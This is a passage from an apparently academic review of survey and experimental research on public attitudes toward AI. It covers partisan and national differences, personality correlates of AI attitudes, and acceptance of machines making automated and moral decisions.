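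The reversal was too quick to reflect a lasting ideological objection to AI. The change from a Democratic to a Republican administration in January 2025 may be part of the explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. That question partly measures trust in whoever is in office. People may also have the government in mind when they answer the question about excitement and concern, although that question doesn't mention it.

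The party gap varies greatly with the question. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Between 2023 and 2026, the share worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov recruits from a panel that people choose to join, the kind of sample Roser left out as less reliable. In Pew's random samples, Democrats and Republicans differed by only 0.17 standard deviations on AI's expected effects on society and 0.12 on its expected effects on themselves.

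In an AP-NORC poll described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), members of both parties were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and Americans had little confidence in either party to manage it.

### Automated decisions about people

None of these questions is about machines that make decisions about people. When researchers ask about such machines, the usual demographic differences often disappear or reverse.

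For *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2024) surveyed 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden in autumn 2021. Respondents read about three systems. One used a 20-item questionnaire to sort unemployed people into groups that received different training and support. Another estimated a child's risk of harm in the family, and a high score could trigger a home visit. The third used facial recognition to pick out people for the police to stop and search, with a fairly high rate of false matches. After each description, respondents rated three statements from 1 to 4 on matters such as whether the system was efficient, objective and just, so the scores measure approval in principle.

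Kaun and colleagues then estimated how approval varied with age, gender and education in each country. The table lists the statistically significant results.

| System | Older people | Men | People with more education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | More favourable in all three countries | No difference | Less favourable in all three countries |
| Child welfare risk | More favourable in Estonia and Germany | Less favourable in Estonia and Germany | No difference |
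| Facial recognition | Less favourable in Estonia and Sweden | No difference | More favourable in Germany and Sweden |

Men were not significantly more favourable than women toward any of the three systems, and no variable had the same effect on attitudes toward all three. Kaun and colleagues suggest that educated people may accept facial recognition because they don't expect the police to stop them by mistake. This explanation fits the job-seeker system less well, because educated people liked it less even though they are generally less likely to be unemployed and so should have little to fear from it.

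The analysis behind these results held constant how suitable people thought automated decisions were for public services in general. The age result therefore means that older people were more favourable to the job-seeker system than younger people with the same general opinion. If older people have a lower opinion of automated decisions overall, the simple averages could show no age difference, or could show that younger people were more favourable.

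The closest the study comes to a political variable is trust in the state, parliament, police and courts. Surprisingly, people with more trust in these institutions were less favourable to the automated systems, although the result was not significant for the job-seeker system in Sweden. This may be partly because the analysis again controlled for how suitable people found automation. If trusting people are also more likely to find automation suitable, this control removes a favourable effect of trust and can leave an unfavourable one.

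Familiarity seems to matter more for specific uses than for AI in general. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned representative surveys about algorithms in 2018, 2020 and 2022. Germans were generally more willing to accept automated decisions in areas where they knew such systems were in use. Acceptance of facial recognition in public spaces rose from 36% in 2018 to 51% in 2022, while average awareness of the applications included in both years rose by more than ten points. Familiarity may increase acceptance, but people who already like technology may also be more likely to hear about its uses.

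The German surveys also suggest that some differences by education reflect which terms people know. In 2022, 75% of people with a lower-level secondary education had heard the term "artificial intelligence", but only 54% had heard "algorithm". Between 2018 and 2022, the share with little or no knowledge of algorithms fell from 31% to 17% among the most educated, but only from 75% to 68% among the least educated. A questionnaire about algorithms, such as the ATAS, may therefore record informed opinions from graduates and guesses from many other people. Age has a similar effect, with 82% of Germans over 60 knowing the term "artificial intelligence" and 69% knowing "algorithm".

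More recent American evidence shows that support for AI depends heavily on the decision. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) asked respondents about several tasks that AI might do alone or with human review. Translating for patients had the most support and deciding health insurance claims had the least. Both are administrative tasks, but only a claims decision can deny someone money. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control. Young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI in medicine would improve patients' health, as they have about AI in general.

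### Countries

Kaun and colleagues' survey shows that it is hard to call one country more favourable to machine decisions than another. The table gives average approval on a scale from 1 to 4, with standard deviations in brackets.

| System | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 (0.67) | 2.47 (0.60) | 2.35 (0.64) |
| Child welfare risk | 2.85 (0.71) | 2.79 (0.66) | 2.90 (0.65) |
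| Facial recognition | 2.83 (0.58) | 2.71 (0.62) | 2.67 (0.67) |

Each country had the highest average rating for one system. The largest difference between countries was 0.20 points, whereas Swedes rated the child welfare system 0.55 points higher than the job-seeker system. In this survey, ratings therefore varied more by the decision the machine makes than by the respondent's country.

The researchers relate the pattern to national traditions, such as Sweden's strong regard for children's rights and the importance of digital government to Estonia's national identity. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. With only one country for each type of welfare state, the data can't separate the effect of the welfare system from the effects of language, history or recent news.

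Translation and response style (how readily people agree with statements or choose the ends of a scale) could also produce differences this small. A habit of agreeing is unlikely to explain why the countries rank differently from one system to another, since it would usually raise a country's scores for all three. But an awkward translation of one scenario could explain a country's high or low score on it. The three statements about each system had alphas between 0.69 and 0.73, which doesn't show that they measure the same thing in every language (measurement invariance).

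These problems are less likely to distort a pattern shared by many countries than a ranking of those countries. In *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, Lippert (2026) reports a Pew survey of 37 countries in which people were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. An error in one translation would not produce that result. Ranking the countries by how worried people are would need stronger evidence, because the order of countries with similar scores could easily depend on how people in each country use the answer scale.

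### What a group difference says about one person

The largest country difference in Kaun and colleagues' survey, between Germans and Estonians on the job-seeker system, shows how a difference can be very reliable and still reveal little about any one person. The averages were 2.47 and 2.27, and the combined standard deviation was about 0.63. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one pair of samples to another, is:

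standard error = 0.63 × √(1/2001 + 1/1500) ≈ 0.022

The observed difference of 0.20 is about nine times as large, so random sampling is an extremely unlikely explanation. To see what the difference means for individuals, it has to be compared with the variation among people:

d = (2.47 − 2.27) / 0.63 ≈ 0.32

If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the share of each curve that overlaps with the other is:

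overlap = 2 × Φ(−d / 2) = 2 × Φ(−0.16) ≈ 0.87

Here Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The two distributions overlap by about 87%. About 62 of every 100 Germans would score above the Estonian average, compared with 50 of every 100 Estonians. Someone guessing from a single score whether a person was German or Estonian would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nationality accounts for about 2% of the variance in approval between these two groups.

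Surveying a hundred times as many people would cut the standard error to about 0.002 but leave the overlap at 87%. A larger sample makes the estimates of the country averages more precise, but it doesn't change how much people within each country differ.

Combining several demographic variables improves prediction only somewhat, as Schepman and Rodway's British results showed. In Fujita and Watamura's Japanese study, demographics explained only about 1% of the variance in acceptance of AI adjudication. Kaun and colleagues' models explained 11% to 28% of the variance in approval, but those models also included people's general opinion of automated decisions, which overlaps with approval.

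Of the two drivers in the collision case, Petra likes AI and Jonas fears it, which is the reverse of the usual gender difference. Such exceptions are common. With a gap of 0.29 standard deviations, a randomly chosen woman would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen man about 42% of the time.

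## Does personality predict attitudes toward AI?

People of the same age, gender, education and nationality still differ widely in how they view AI, so psychologists have looked at personality as another explanation. Most use the Big Five, broad traits that stay fairly stable in adults. Openness is curiosity, imagination and a liking for new things. Conscientiousness is being organised, hard-working and reliable. Extraversion is being sociable, assertive and energetic. Agreeableness is being compassionate, respectful and inclined to trust others. Neuroticism, which some questionnaires call negative emotionality, is a tendency toward anxiety, sadness and mood swings.

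### Eleven predictions tested with the ATTARI-12

Stein and colleagues gave 298 Americans, about two thirds of them men, the ATTARI-12 and a 44-item Big Five questionnaire. They also measured the Dark Triad, which consists of Machiavellianism (manipulating other people), psychopathy (antisocial impulses and little anxiety) and narcissism (feeling superior and entitled). Five more items measured conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe that governments and secret organisations hide what is really going on.

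The researchers registered eleven predictions before collecting data. They expected open people to be excited by AI's possibilities, conscientious people to be wary of a technology whose behaviour is hard to anticipate, and neurotic people to be anxious about it. They expected extraverts and agreeable people to be more favourable, as some earlier studies of automation had found. They expected Machiavellian people to be less favourable because they might fear that AI surveillance would expose their manipulation, though the researchers recognised that such people might also not mind unethical uses of AI. They expected people high in psychopathy to like AI because they are less fearful, and narcissists to like it because they tend to be outgoing and open.

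Each correlation in the table is between attitude and a single predictor. Each coefficient is the expected difference in attitude, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation on that predictor but are alike on the other ten.

| Predictor | Predicted link with favourable attitudes | Correlation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Positive | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | Negative | 0.08 | −0.01 |
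| Extraversion | Positive | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | Positive | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Neuroticism | Negative | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Machiavellianism | Negative | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| Psychopathy | Positive | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Narcissism | Positive | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Conspiracy mentality | Negative | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Older age | Negative | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Being male | Positive | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Only the coefficients for agreeableness, conspiracy mentality and age were statistically significant, all in the predicted direction. Openness was just short of significance (p = 0.065). Together the eleven predictors explained 14% of the variance in attitudes, or about 11% after a standard adjustment for the number of predictors. The Big Five contributed 8 percentage points, conspiracy mentality 4, age and gender 2, and the Dark Triad less than 1.

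If none of the eleven predictors had any real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. A strict correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold for each one to 0.05 / 11, or about 0.0045. Agreeableness and conspiracy mentality remain significant at that threshold, with p-values below 0.001, but age (p = 0.005) narrowly does not.

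The traits also overlap, which makes their separate coefficients imprecise. Agreeableness correlated at 0.54 with conscientiousness, −0.53 with neuroticism and −0.50 with both Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and its coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.43. Overlap also explains why neuroticism has a slightly negative correlation with favourable attitudes but a slightly positive coefficient. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, so the change of sign has no psychological meaning.

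### Introverts and people who distrust corporations

Schepman and Rodway gave the GAAIS and a 30-item Big Five questionnaire to 300 British adults in July 2021. They added a 13-item scale of distrust of corporations, with items such as "Corporations are driven by greed", and a six-item scale of trust in people generally. The GAAIS has separate scores for hopes and worries, so a trait could be related to one and not the other.

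Introverts were more hopeful about AI and less worried about it than extraverts. Agreeable and conscientious people were less worried but not significantly more hopeful. Openness and neuroticism did not predict scores on either subscale. People who distrusted corporations were less hopeful and more worried, while people who trusted others in general were more hopeful but not significantly less worried.

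Schepman and Rodway made two opposite predictions about extraversion, so a significant result in either direction would have supported one of them. One prediction was that introverts would like AI, because it can replace some dealings with people. They point out that extraverts tend to like technologies that give them an audience, such as TikTok, whereas introverts may prefer ones that let them avoid unnecessary contact, such as self-service checkouts.

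The wording of the GAAIS may explain part of this result. One positive item is about preferring an AI system to a human for routine transactions, and an introvert might agree with it because they want to talk to fewer people. But introverts also expressed fewer worries on the negative subscale, where no item mentions dealing with people. Schepman and Rodway suggest that introverts tolerate AI's drawbacks because they value what it offers them.

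### Results from China and Japan

*The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 253 students at universities in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu between July and October 2025, using a 15-item Chinese version of the GAAIS and a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. Students who were more open or more agreeable were more hopeful and less worried about AI. Conscientious students were less hopeful, and neurotic students were more worried.

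Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, tested a Japanese version of the GAAIS on a much larger sample of 3,689 adults in Japan, with an average age of 52. They measured the Big Five with only ten items, two for each trait. Scores on the positive subscale rose with all the traits except neuroticism.

For the American, Chinese and Japanese samples, the table of the four studies gives simple correlations. A positive number always means that people who scored higher on the trait tended to have a more favourable attitude. For the British sample, it gives the direction of the significant results after controlling for the other traits, demographics and both trust measures. In the American and Chinese samples, chance alone could easily produce a correlation between −0.12 and 0.12.

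| Trait | 298 Americans, overall attitude | 300 Britons | 253 Chinese students, more hope / less worry | 3,689 Japanese, more hope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | No significant link | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | Less worry | −0.21 / 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | Less hope, more worry | −0.03 / 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | Less worry | 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.21 |
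| Neuroticism | −0.07 | No significant link | −0.04 / −0.26 | −0.17 |

Agreeableness correlates at about 0.2 with hopes for AI or overall attitude toward it in America, China and Japan. The correlations for conscientiousness vary the most between countries and differ in sign.

The table leaves out the Japanese results for worries because their direction is unclear. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat a high score on the negative subscale as hostility to AI, which would mean that agreeable, conscientious and open people were less hostile. But the same scores correlated at −0.37 with a separate scale of distrust in AI. People who are hostile to AI should distrust it more, so one of the two scales may be scored in the opposite direction from the one described.

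### Why do the studies disagree?

Chance explains some of the disagreement, because these associations are weak and most of the samples are small. Suppose a trait truly correlates with attitudes at 0.10. A study of 298 people would find a significant correlation only about 40% of the time. If two such studies were run, both would find it about 16% of the time, just one would find it about 48% of the time, and neither would find it about 36% of the time. Disagreement about significance is therefore the most likely of the three outcomes, even if the trait has the same effect in both populations.

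The correlations for conscientiousness, however, differ too much between samples to be due to chance. The gap between −0.21 in the Chinese sample and 0.30 in the Japanese sample is about eight times its standard error. For openness, the gap between 0.14 in the American sample and 0.37 in the Chinese sample is nearly three times its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance either.

Some disagreements arise because the researchers controlled for different variables. The Big Five questionnaire in the British study counts trust as one of three components of agreeableness, and the analysis also included a separate measure of general trust. The coefficient for agreeableness therefore reflects mainly the other two components, compassion and respectfulness. If agreeable people are hopeful about AI because they trust others, controlling for general trust would remove that effect, which may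 be why general trust predicted hopes in Britain and agreeableness did not. Stein and colleagues' analysis did not include general trust. The closest variable it included was conspiracy mentality, which correlated with agreeableness at only −0.15, so controlling for it could remove little of such an effect.

Holding a trait constant can also make another one look more important. Among the Chinese students, agreeableness had a correlation of 0.19 with hopes but a coefficient of 0.38. With two predictors, the coefficient for agreeableness (A) when conscientiousness (C) is held constant is:

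coefficient of A = (r of A with attitude − r of C with attitude × r of A with C) / (1 − (r of A with C)²)

If the two traits correlate at 0.45, slightly less than in the American sample, the coefficient for agreeableness is (0.19 + 0.21 × 0.45) / (1 − 0.45²), or about 0.36. It is larger than the correlation between agreeableness and hope because agreeable students also tend to be conscientious, and conscientious students were less hopeful. The coefficient is a narrower measure than the correlation because it compares agreeable students only with others who are equally conscientious.

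Qi and colleagues also chose their predictors after looking at the data. They kept only traits with significant correlations, then used a stepwise procedure to select those that most improved the model. Their models, which also included demographics, explained about a quarter of the variance in each score. But selecting and testing predictors on the same 253 people usually makes a model look better than it would in a new sample.

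The choice of questionnaire may also matter, because one trait can have opposite effects on different parts of an attitude. *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) measured feelings about AI separately from beliefs about its usefulness and sociality in 1,530 South Korean adults. According to Stein and colleagues, conscientious people in that study had more negative emotions about AI but also expected it to work well. These effects could cancel out on a questionnaire that combines feelings and beliefs, such as the ATTARI-12, and may have done so in the American sample. In the South Korean study, extraversion was associated with negative emotions and low expectations of how well AI functions, which supports the British result for introverts in a much larger sample.

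Reverse-coding also creates apparent conflicts between studies. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Kaya and colleagues, including Schepman and Rodway, as finding that agreeableness predicted negative attitudes toward AI. But the study used the GAAIS, on which a high score on the negative subscale means few worries. Read that way, agreeable people were more forgiving of AI, as in the other results.

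Differences between populations are harder to test. Qi and colleagues suggest that collectivist norms may strengthen the link between agreeableness and tolerance of AI in East Asia, but agreeableness had about the same correlation with attitudes in America as with hopes in China and Japan. Medical students may also be more alike than other people. Their extraversion scores had a standard deviation of only 0.43, compared with 0.81 among the British adults, who completed a shorter version of the same questionnaire. If this is because few of the students were very introverted or extraverted, a correlation of −0.20 in the general population would shrink to about −0.11 among the students, and a study of 253 people would usually fail to detect it.

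*Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* found that among senior pre-clinical students in China, the more conscientious ones expected AI to have a better effect on medical education and on doctors' core skills. Being a Chinese medical student therefore can't by itself explain why conscientious people were less hopeful about AI. The study asked about AI's effects on medicine, whereas the GAAIS also asks whether AI is exciting and whether respondents want to use it. A conscientious student could expect AI to improve medicine and still have little enthusiasm for it.

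Results for extraversion are also mixed outside medicine. In *Big Five personality traits, attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, Przyborowska found that among 429 university students of foreign languages, those who were more extraverted and conscientious viewed AI more favourably. According to PsyPost's *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, the same two traits predicted positive perceptions of AI among 281 Arab participants, while agreeableness predicted them among 281 British participants. People prone to worry viewed AI more negatively in both groups.

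Those British results may not independently replicate earlier ones. *Do Personality Traits Impact the Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence?* (Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues, 2024) had already linked agreeableness and neuroticism to attitudes toward AI in a British sample, and Raian Ali worked on both studies.

Research on robots had the same problem earlier. Robert, of the University of Michigan, meta-analyzed 26 studies and found that personality was positively related to acceptance of robots overall. The strength of the relationship varied greatly with the trait, the robot's task, the region, and the age and gender mix of the sample. Its size may not apply to AI, because people react partly to a robot's body. But the variation suggests that no single coefficient for a trait will fit every population and use.

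### Distrust of AI or of the people behind it?

Measures of trust predicted attitudes about as well as the whole Big Five in the British study, even though there were only two of them. After accounting for demographics, the Big Five explained 4.5% of the variance in hopes and 9.9% in worries. Adding corporate distrust and general trust explained a further 5.2% and 9.9%. (The paper prints the figures for hopes as 0.45 and 0.52, but they fit the total of 24.1% only if the decimal point is one place further left.)

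Part of the result for worries about AI comes from asking people similar questions twice. Two of the eight negative GAAIS items are about how people use AI, namely that organisations use it unethically and that it is used to spy on people. Someone who thinks corporations are greedy will probably agree with the first, whatever they think of the technology.

Yamaguchi and colleagues dropped the item about organisations from their Japanese version because it was only weakly related to the other negative items (loading 0.17). They argue that answers to such questions often reflect trust in institutions, which they describe as higher in Japan than in many Western countries. A difference between British and Japanese scores on the full scale could therefore reflect cynicism about institutions rather than attitudes toward AI.

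This overlap can't explain everything, because corporate distrust also predicted lower scores on the positive subscale, which has no items about how organisations behave. Schepman and Rodway suggest that people credit AI's benefits partly to individuals and blame its harms on corporations. That would explain why general trust predicted only the positive subscale, but not why corporate distrust predicted both subscales, so they add that strong suspicion of corporations may make some people view AI more negatively overall.

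Conspiracy mentality is a better test in one respect. Its items are about society, governments and secret organisations and don't mention AI, so its correlation of −0.22 with the ATTARI-12 doesn't come from similar wording. Stein and colleagues attribute their results for both agreeableness and conspiracy mentality to trust. Few people can check how an AI system works, so their opinion of it depends partly on whether they trust those who build and run it. Rózsa and colleagues found a related pattern among 704 Hungarians, mostly young women. Those with stronger schizotypal tendencies, such as suspiciousness and magical thinking, had more negative attitudes toward AI.

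None of these studies shows whether suspicious people object to the technology or to those who control it, because none varied who was in control. A direct test would describe the same system to everyone but tell some people that a company runs it and others that a public hospital or a court does. If people who distrust corporations were more negative only about the company's system, their objection would be to the operator. Schepman and Rodway cite experiments by Yokoi and colleagues on medical care and automated vehicles that suggest the objection is to the operator. People were more willing to trust an organisation or system to manage risks for them when they thought it shared their values.

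The distinction matters for a driver like Jonas, who thinks AI will make a few companies too powerful. He would score high on corporate distrust and low on the GAAIS, but he accepts software in the traffic court, where the decision belongs to the state. Someone else may trust technology companies and distrust the courts. Kaun and colleagues found in their survey that even trust in public institutions doesn't reliably go with approval of automated public services.

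### Curiosity and need for cognition

Openness includes curiosity, so its correlations of 0.14 to 0.37 with favourable attitudes suggest that curious people like AI more. Schepman and Rodway found no such link, and propose that their questionnaire gave too little weight to curiosity, with two items about it and four about creativity and imagination. But Qi and colleagues used a longer version that gives curiosity the same one-third share, and openness was their strongest correlate of hopes about AI. The difference is more likely to come from the population, from chance, or from the variables that Schepman and Rodway's British analysis controlled for, including computer expertise.

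Need for cognition, a narrower trait than openness, is the tendency to enjoy thinking hard. *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI* (2025) links it to greater acceptance of AI among British and Arab participants. People who felt they controlled what happened to them were also more accepting. Openness mattered more in the British sample and conscientiousness in the Arab one, but personality as a whole had a weaker effect than the researchers expected. People who enjoy thinking may also know more about AI and use it more, so a study would have to measure both knowledge and use to tell whether need for cognition has its own effect.

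### How large are the replicated associations?

Agreeableness has the best record of predicting attitudes toward AI. Its average correlation with hopes for AI or overall attitude toward it is about 0.21 across the American, Chinese and Japanese samples, or roughly 4% of the variance, and the British study found that agreeable people had fewer worries. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 57 of every 100 people with above-average agreeableness would have above-average attitudes toward AI, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Correcting the American correlation for the reliability of both questionnaires raises it only from 0.22 to about 0.25, so random measurement error isn't the main reason the association is weak.

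The correlation for openness averages about 0.27 across the same three samples, but the estimates vary much more, and the British study found no significant link. Neuroticism seems to be related more to worries about AI than to hopes for it. Its correlation with worries was 0.26 among the Chinese medical students, and the second group of Chinese students showed the same pattern for concerns about data privacy. The American and British studies found no significant effect of neuroticism. Suspicion was associated with unfavourable attitudes in America, Britain and Hungary, but each study measured a different kind of suspicion, so the size of the association is uncertain. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that introverts or conscientious people like AI either more or less than other people do.

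People's experience with AI predicts their attitudes better than most of these traits. In Rózsa and colleagues' Hungarian sample, frequency of AI use was the strongest predictor of both GAAIS scores. In the Japanese sample, frequency of generative AI use correlated with hopes at 0.31. Trust in AI's usefulness to society correlated with hopes at 0.62, partly because the two scales cover similar things. *Is trust in artificial intelligence systems related to user personality?*, a review of 58 studies, orders traits, trust and behaviour from broad to specific, starting with broad traits like the Big Five, then narrower traits such as a general propensity to trust, then trust in a particular system, and finally specific behaviour such as following its recommendation.

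Agreeableness is only weakly associated with general attitudes toward AI, so if personality influences acceptance of a machine's decision only through those attitudes, the association between agreeableness and acceptance would be very small. If agreeableness correlates at 0.21 with attitudes, and attitudes correlate at 0.40 with acceptance, then agreeableness would correlate with acceptance at 0.21 × 0.40, or about 0.08, and account for less than 1% of the variance.

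## Do people with favourable attitudes accept machines in moral decisions?

That calculation used an assumed correlation of 0.40 between attitudes and acceptance. Moral decisions are a hard test of this assumption because many people object to machines making them at all. Most experiments on the subject compare average reactions to a machine and to a human, but a few also measure individual attitudes and can therefore show whether people who like AI object less.

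### Does a moral decision need a mind?

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 2018) reports nine studies, most of them about approval in principle. Participants were averse to machines making driving, legal, medical and military decisions with moral consequences. They objected even when the outcome was good, so an expectation that machines would choose badly doesn't fully explain their aversion.

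Bigman and Gray argue that people are averse to machines making moral decisions because machines seem to lack a complete mind. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds distinguish agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. A doctor deciding whether to risk an operation needs agency to work out the odds and experience to care what happens to the patient. People doubt that machines fully have either, and these doubts statistically accounted for part of the aversion. But this kind of analysis can't establish whether the doubts or the aversion came first, because someone who already dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate its mind poorly for that reason.

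The last three studies tested whether people accept machines more when the machines only give advice, seem more able to feel, or seem more expert. Some of these changes reduced the aversion, but it was hard to eliminate.

The explanation also predicts that someone who believes AI understands suffering will accept its moral decisions more readily than someone who regards it as a calculator, even if both enjoy using it. General attitude questionnaires hardly cover this belief.

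### Do people object to the weighing of costs and benefits?

Another explanation, from Dietvorst and Bartels, is that people expect an algorithm to maximise, meaning that it picks whichever option scores best on some measure and ignores everything else. This resembles consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences make it right or wrong. Many people think some actions are wrong whatever they achieve, so they may object to a decision-maker that considers only results.

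They tested this expectation with 707 American online workers, who each read about one of seven decisions by a health insurer, such as whether to cover a prescribed medicine or which customers to send advertisements to. Participants rated how likely an employee and an algorithm were to decide by maximising measurable outcomes. They rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was about the same for all seven decisions.

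A second study asked 706 people whether they would leave the insurer if it started using an algorithm for one of these decisions, from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). This measures willingness to act, but only as a stated intention. The average was 1.81 for sending advertisements and 3.38 for covering medicines. Participants also rated their moral conviction about the decision, which is how closely their feelings about it reflected their core beliefs about right and wrong. Across the seven decisions, average moral conviction and average intention to leave correlated at 0.93.

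Among individual participants the correlation was only 0.42. The 0.93 is a correlation across decisions, and averaging about a hundred people per decision removes most of the variation between individuals. With the type of decision held constant, moral conviction accounted for just under 10% of the remaining variance in people's intentions.

In the most direct test of the explanation, 1,605 new participants read about the medicines decision, which the insurer assigned either to a new employee or to an algorithm. In half the cases, they also read that the company would train the new decision-maker to weigh only measurable costs and benefits. The table shows the average intention to leave the insurer, excluding participants who failed a comprehension check.

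| Decision-maker | No such training | Trained to maximise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 | 0.17 |

Training made people much less tolerant of the employee but only slightly less tolerant of the algorithm, presumably because they already expected an algorithm to maximise. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 points to 0.42. On these figures, the expectation of maximising explains about half of the objection to the algorithm. It may explain more, because participants could have assumed that a trained employee would still respect some moral rules. Bigman and Gray's explanation could account for the rest.

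Experiments on moral advice also suggest that both explanations are partly right. According to the University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions*, people trusted both human and artificial advisers less when their advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed at the best outcome for the majority. This supports Dietvorst and Bartels. But people also trusted the artificial adviser less than a human who gave identical advice, so the content of the advice can't fully explain the distrust.

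An insurer's algorithm probably maximises something that benefits the insurer, so participants who objected to it may have been thinking of profit. They might have minded less if a hospital had used the same method to save as many patients as possible. Dietvorst and Bartels recognise that a company's goals may make maximising less tolerable, but they didn't vary the goal.

The kind of decision accounted for about 19% of the variance in intentions to leave the insurer. The other 81% was variation among people who had read about the same decision, and attitudes might explain this variation.

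### Life-or-death and everyday dilemmas

Armbruster and Strobel (2026) looked for personal characteristics that predict willingness to let a machine decide. They used eight dilemmas, four about life and death and four from everyday life, with samples of 162 and 247 people. Everyday dilemmas aren't necessarily trivial, since in a related project Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024) defined low-stakes dilemmas as having substantial but not lethal consequences.

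People who were more accepting of AI in general were more willing to let a machine decide in both kinds of dilemma. This is the clearest evidence that a favourable attitude carries over to moral decisions, although part of the association may come from overlap between the two measures.

Participants' own moral choices also predicted their willingness to let a machine decide, but in opposite directions in the two kinds of dilemma. A general liking for machines can't explain this pattern. People may guess what the machine would choose and let it decide when they expect it to agree with them. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save five, and who thinks machines maximise the number of lives saved, would then have a reason to delegate. People may also delegate choices they would find painful to make, and this motive could be stronger in one kind of dilemma than in the other. In Liu and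 Moore's experiments, participants read the machine's verdict before judging it, so they didn't need to guess.

People who were more familiar with AI were less willing to hand decisions to a machine, but only in the life-or-death dilemmas. Frequent users have probably seen AI make confident mistakes, which matter more when someone could die. If so, they would be more selective about what they hand over, rather than hostile to machines in general.

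A much broader American survey found the opposite tendency. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 uses and treatments of AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Each of 589 adults rated the acceptability of twelve of them from 1 to 7, a measure of approval in principle. After adjusting each person's average for the items they had seen, the researchers found that people with more experience of AI were more accepting (r = 0.22). Experience with a specific use was also associated with greater acceptance of that use, with a median correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations.

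The two results may be compatible, because few of the 100 items are life-or-death decisions and an average over twelve items could hide a reversal on one or two. The difference could also arise partly because, if an analysis includes both familiarity with AI and acceptance of it, the coefficient for familiarity reflects differences among people who accept AI equally. That coefficient can be negative even if familiar people are, on average, slightly more willing than others to let a machine decide. For example, if familiarity correlates at 0.40 with acceptance and 0.05 with willingness, and acceptance correlates at 0.45 with willingness, the coefficient for familiarity would be about −0.15.

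With samples of 162 and 247, the analysis could also have missed a modest effect of familiarity in everyday dilemmas.

### A robot nurse and a patient who refuses medicine

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, used a standard attitude questionnaire and found a weak association between attitudes and acceptance. Their 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read a story set in 2035 about a nurse, Lena, whose patient refused a medicine because it was unpleasant. Lena was a human in half the versions and a robot in the other half. She explained why the medicine mattered, then either respected the patient's decision or insisted that the patient take it.

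Participants rated Lena's behaviour on 16 items, which the researchers averaged into a moral acceptance score from 1 to 7. They also completed a 12-item Portuguese version of the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale. The two scores correlated at −0.16, so attitudes toward robots accounted for less than 3% of the variance in acceptance. Both questionnaires were reliable (alphas of 0.88 and 0.90), and correcting for random error strengthens the correlation only to about −0.18.

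Lena's decision mattered much more than people's attitudes toward robots. Average acceptance was 5.16 when she respected the patient's wishes and 4.54 when she didn't. Because the correlation between attitude and acceptance was only −0.16, two people's attitudes would have to differ by about three and a half standard deviations for their expected acceptance to differ by the same amount.

The correlation of −0.16 combines the answers of people who read about the robot with those of people who read about the human nurse, so it doesn't measure acceptance of the robot alone. People who disliked robots seem to have been less accepting of the human nurse too. Soares and colleagues checked whether each control variable had a similar relationship with the outcome in every condition. Attitudes toward robots failed this check for Lena's competence, so they left the variable out of that analysis, but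 they kept it in the analysis of acceptance. If attitudes had mattered only for the robot, the correlation would have been about −0.32 in the half of the sample that read about the robot and zero in the other half.

One explanation is that the human nurse in the scenario also followed instructions from an AI system. Another is that some people give low ratings to whatever they read. Participants completed the attitude questionnaire after judging Lena, so their reaction to the story could also have influenced their answers about robots.

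Participants found the robot's behaviour as acceptable as the human's. This differs from Bigman and Gray's results, probably in part because judging a decision already made isn't the same as deciding who should make it. The severity of the action may matter too, since Lena insists but doesn't use force. Soares and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues in which the nurse had instructions to medicate the patient by force. People found a robot less acceptable than a human when it forcibly medicated the patient, but equally acceptable when it respected the patient's wishes.

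### Would people let AI score their morals?

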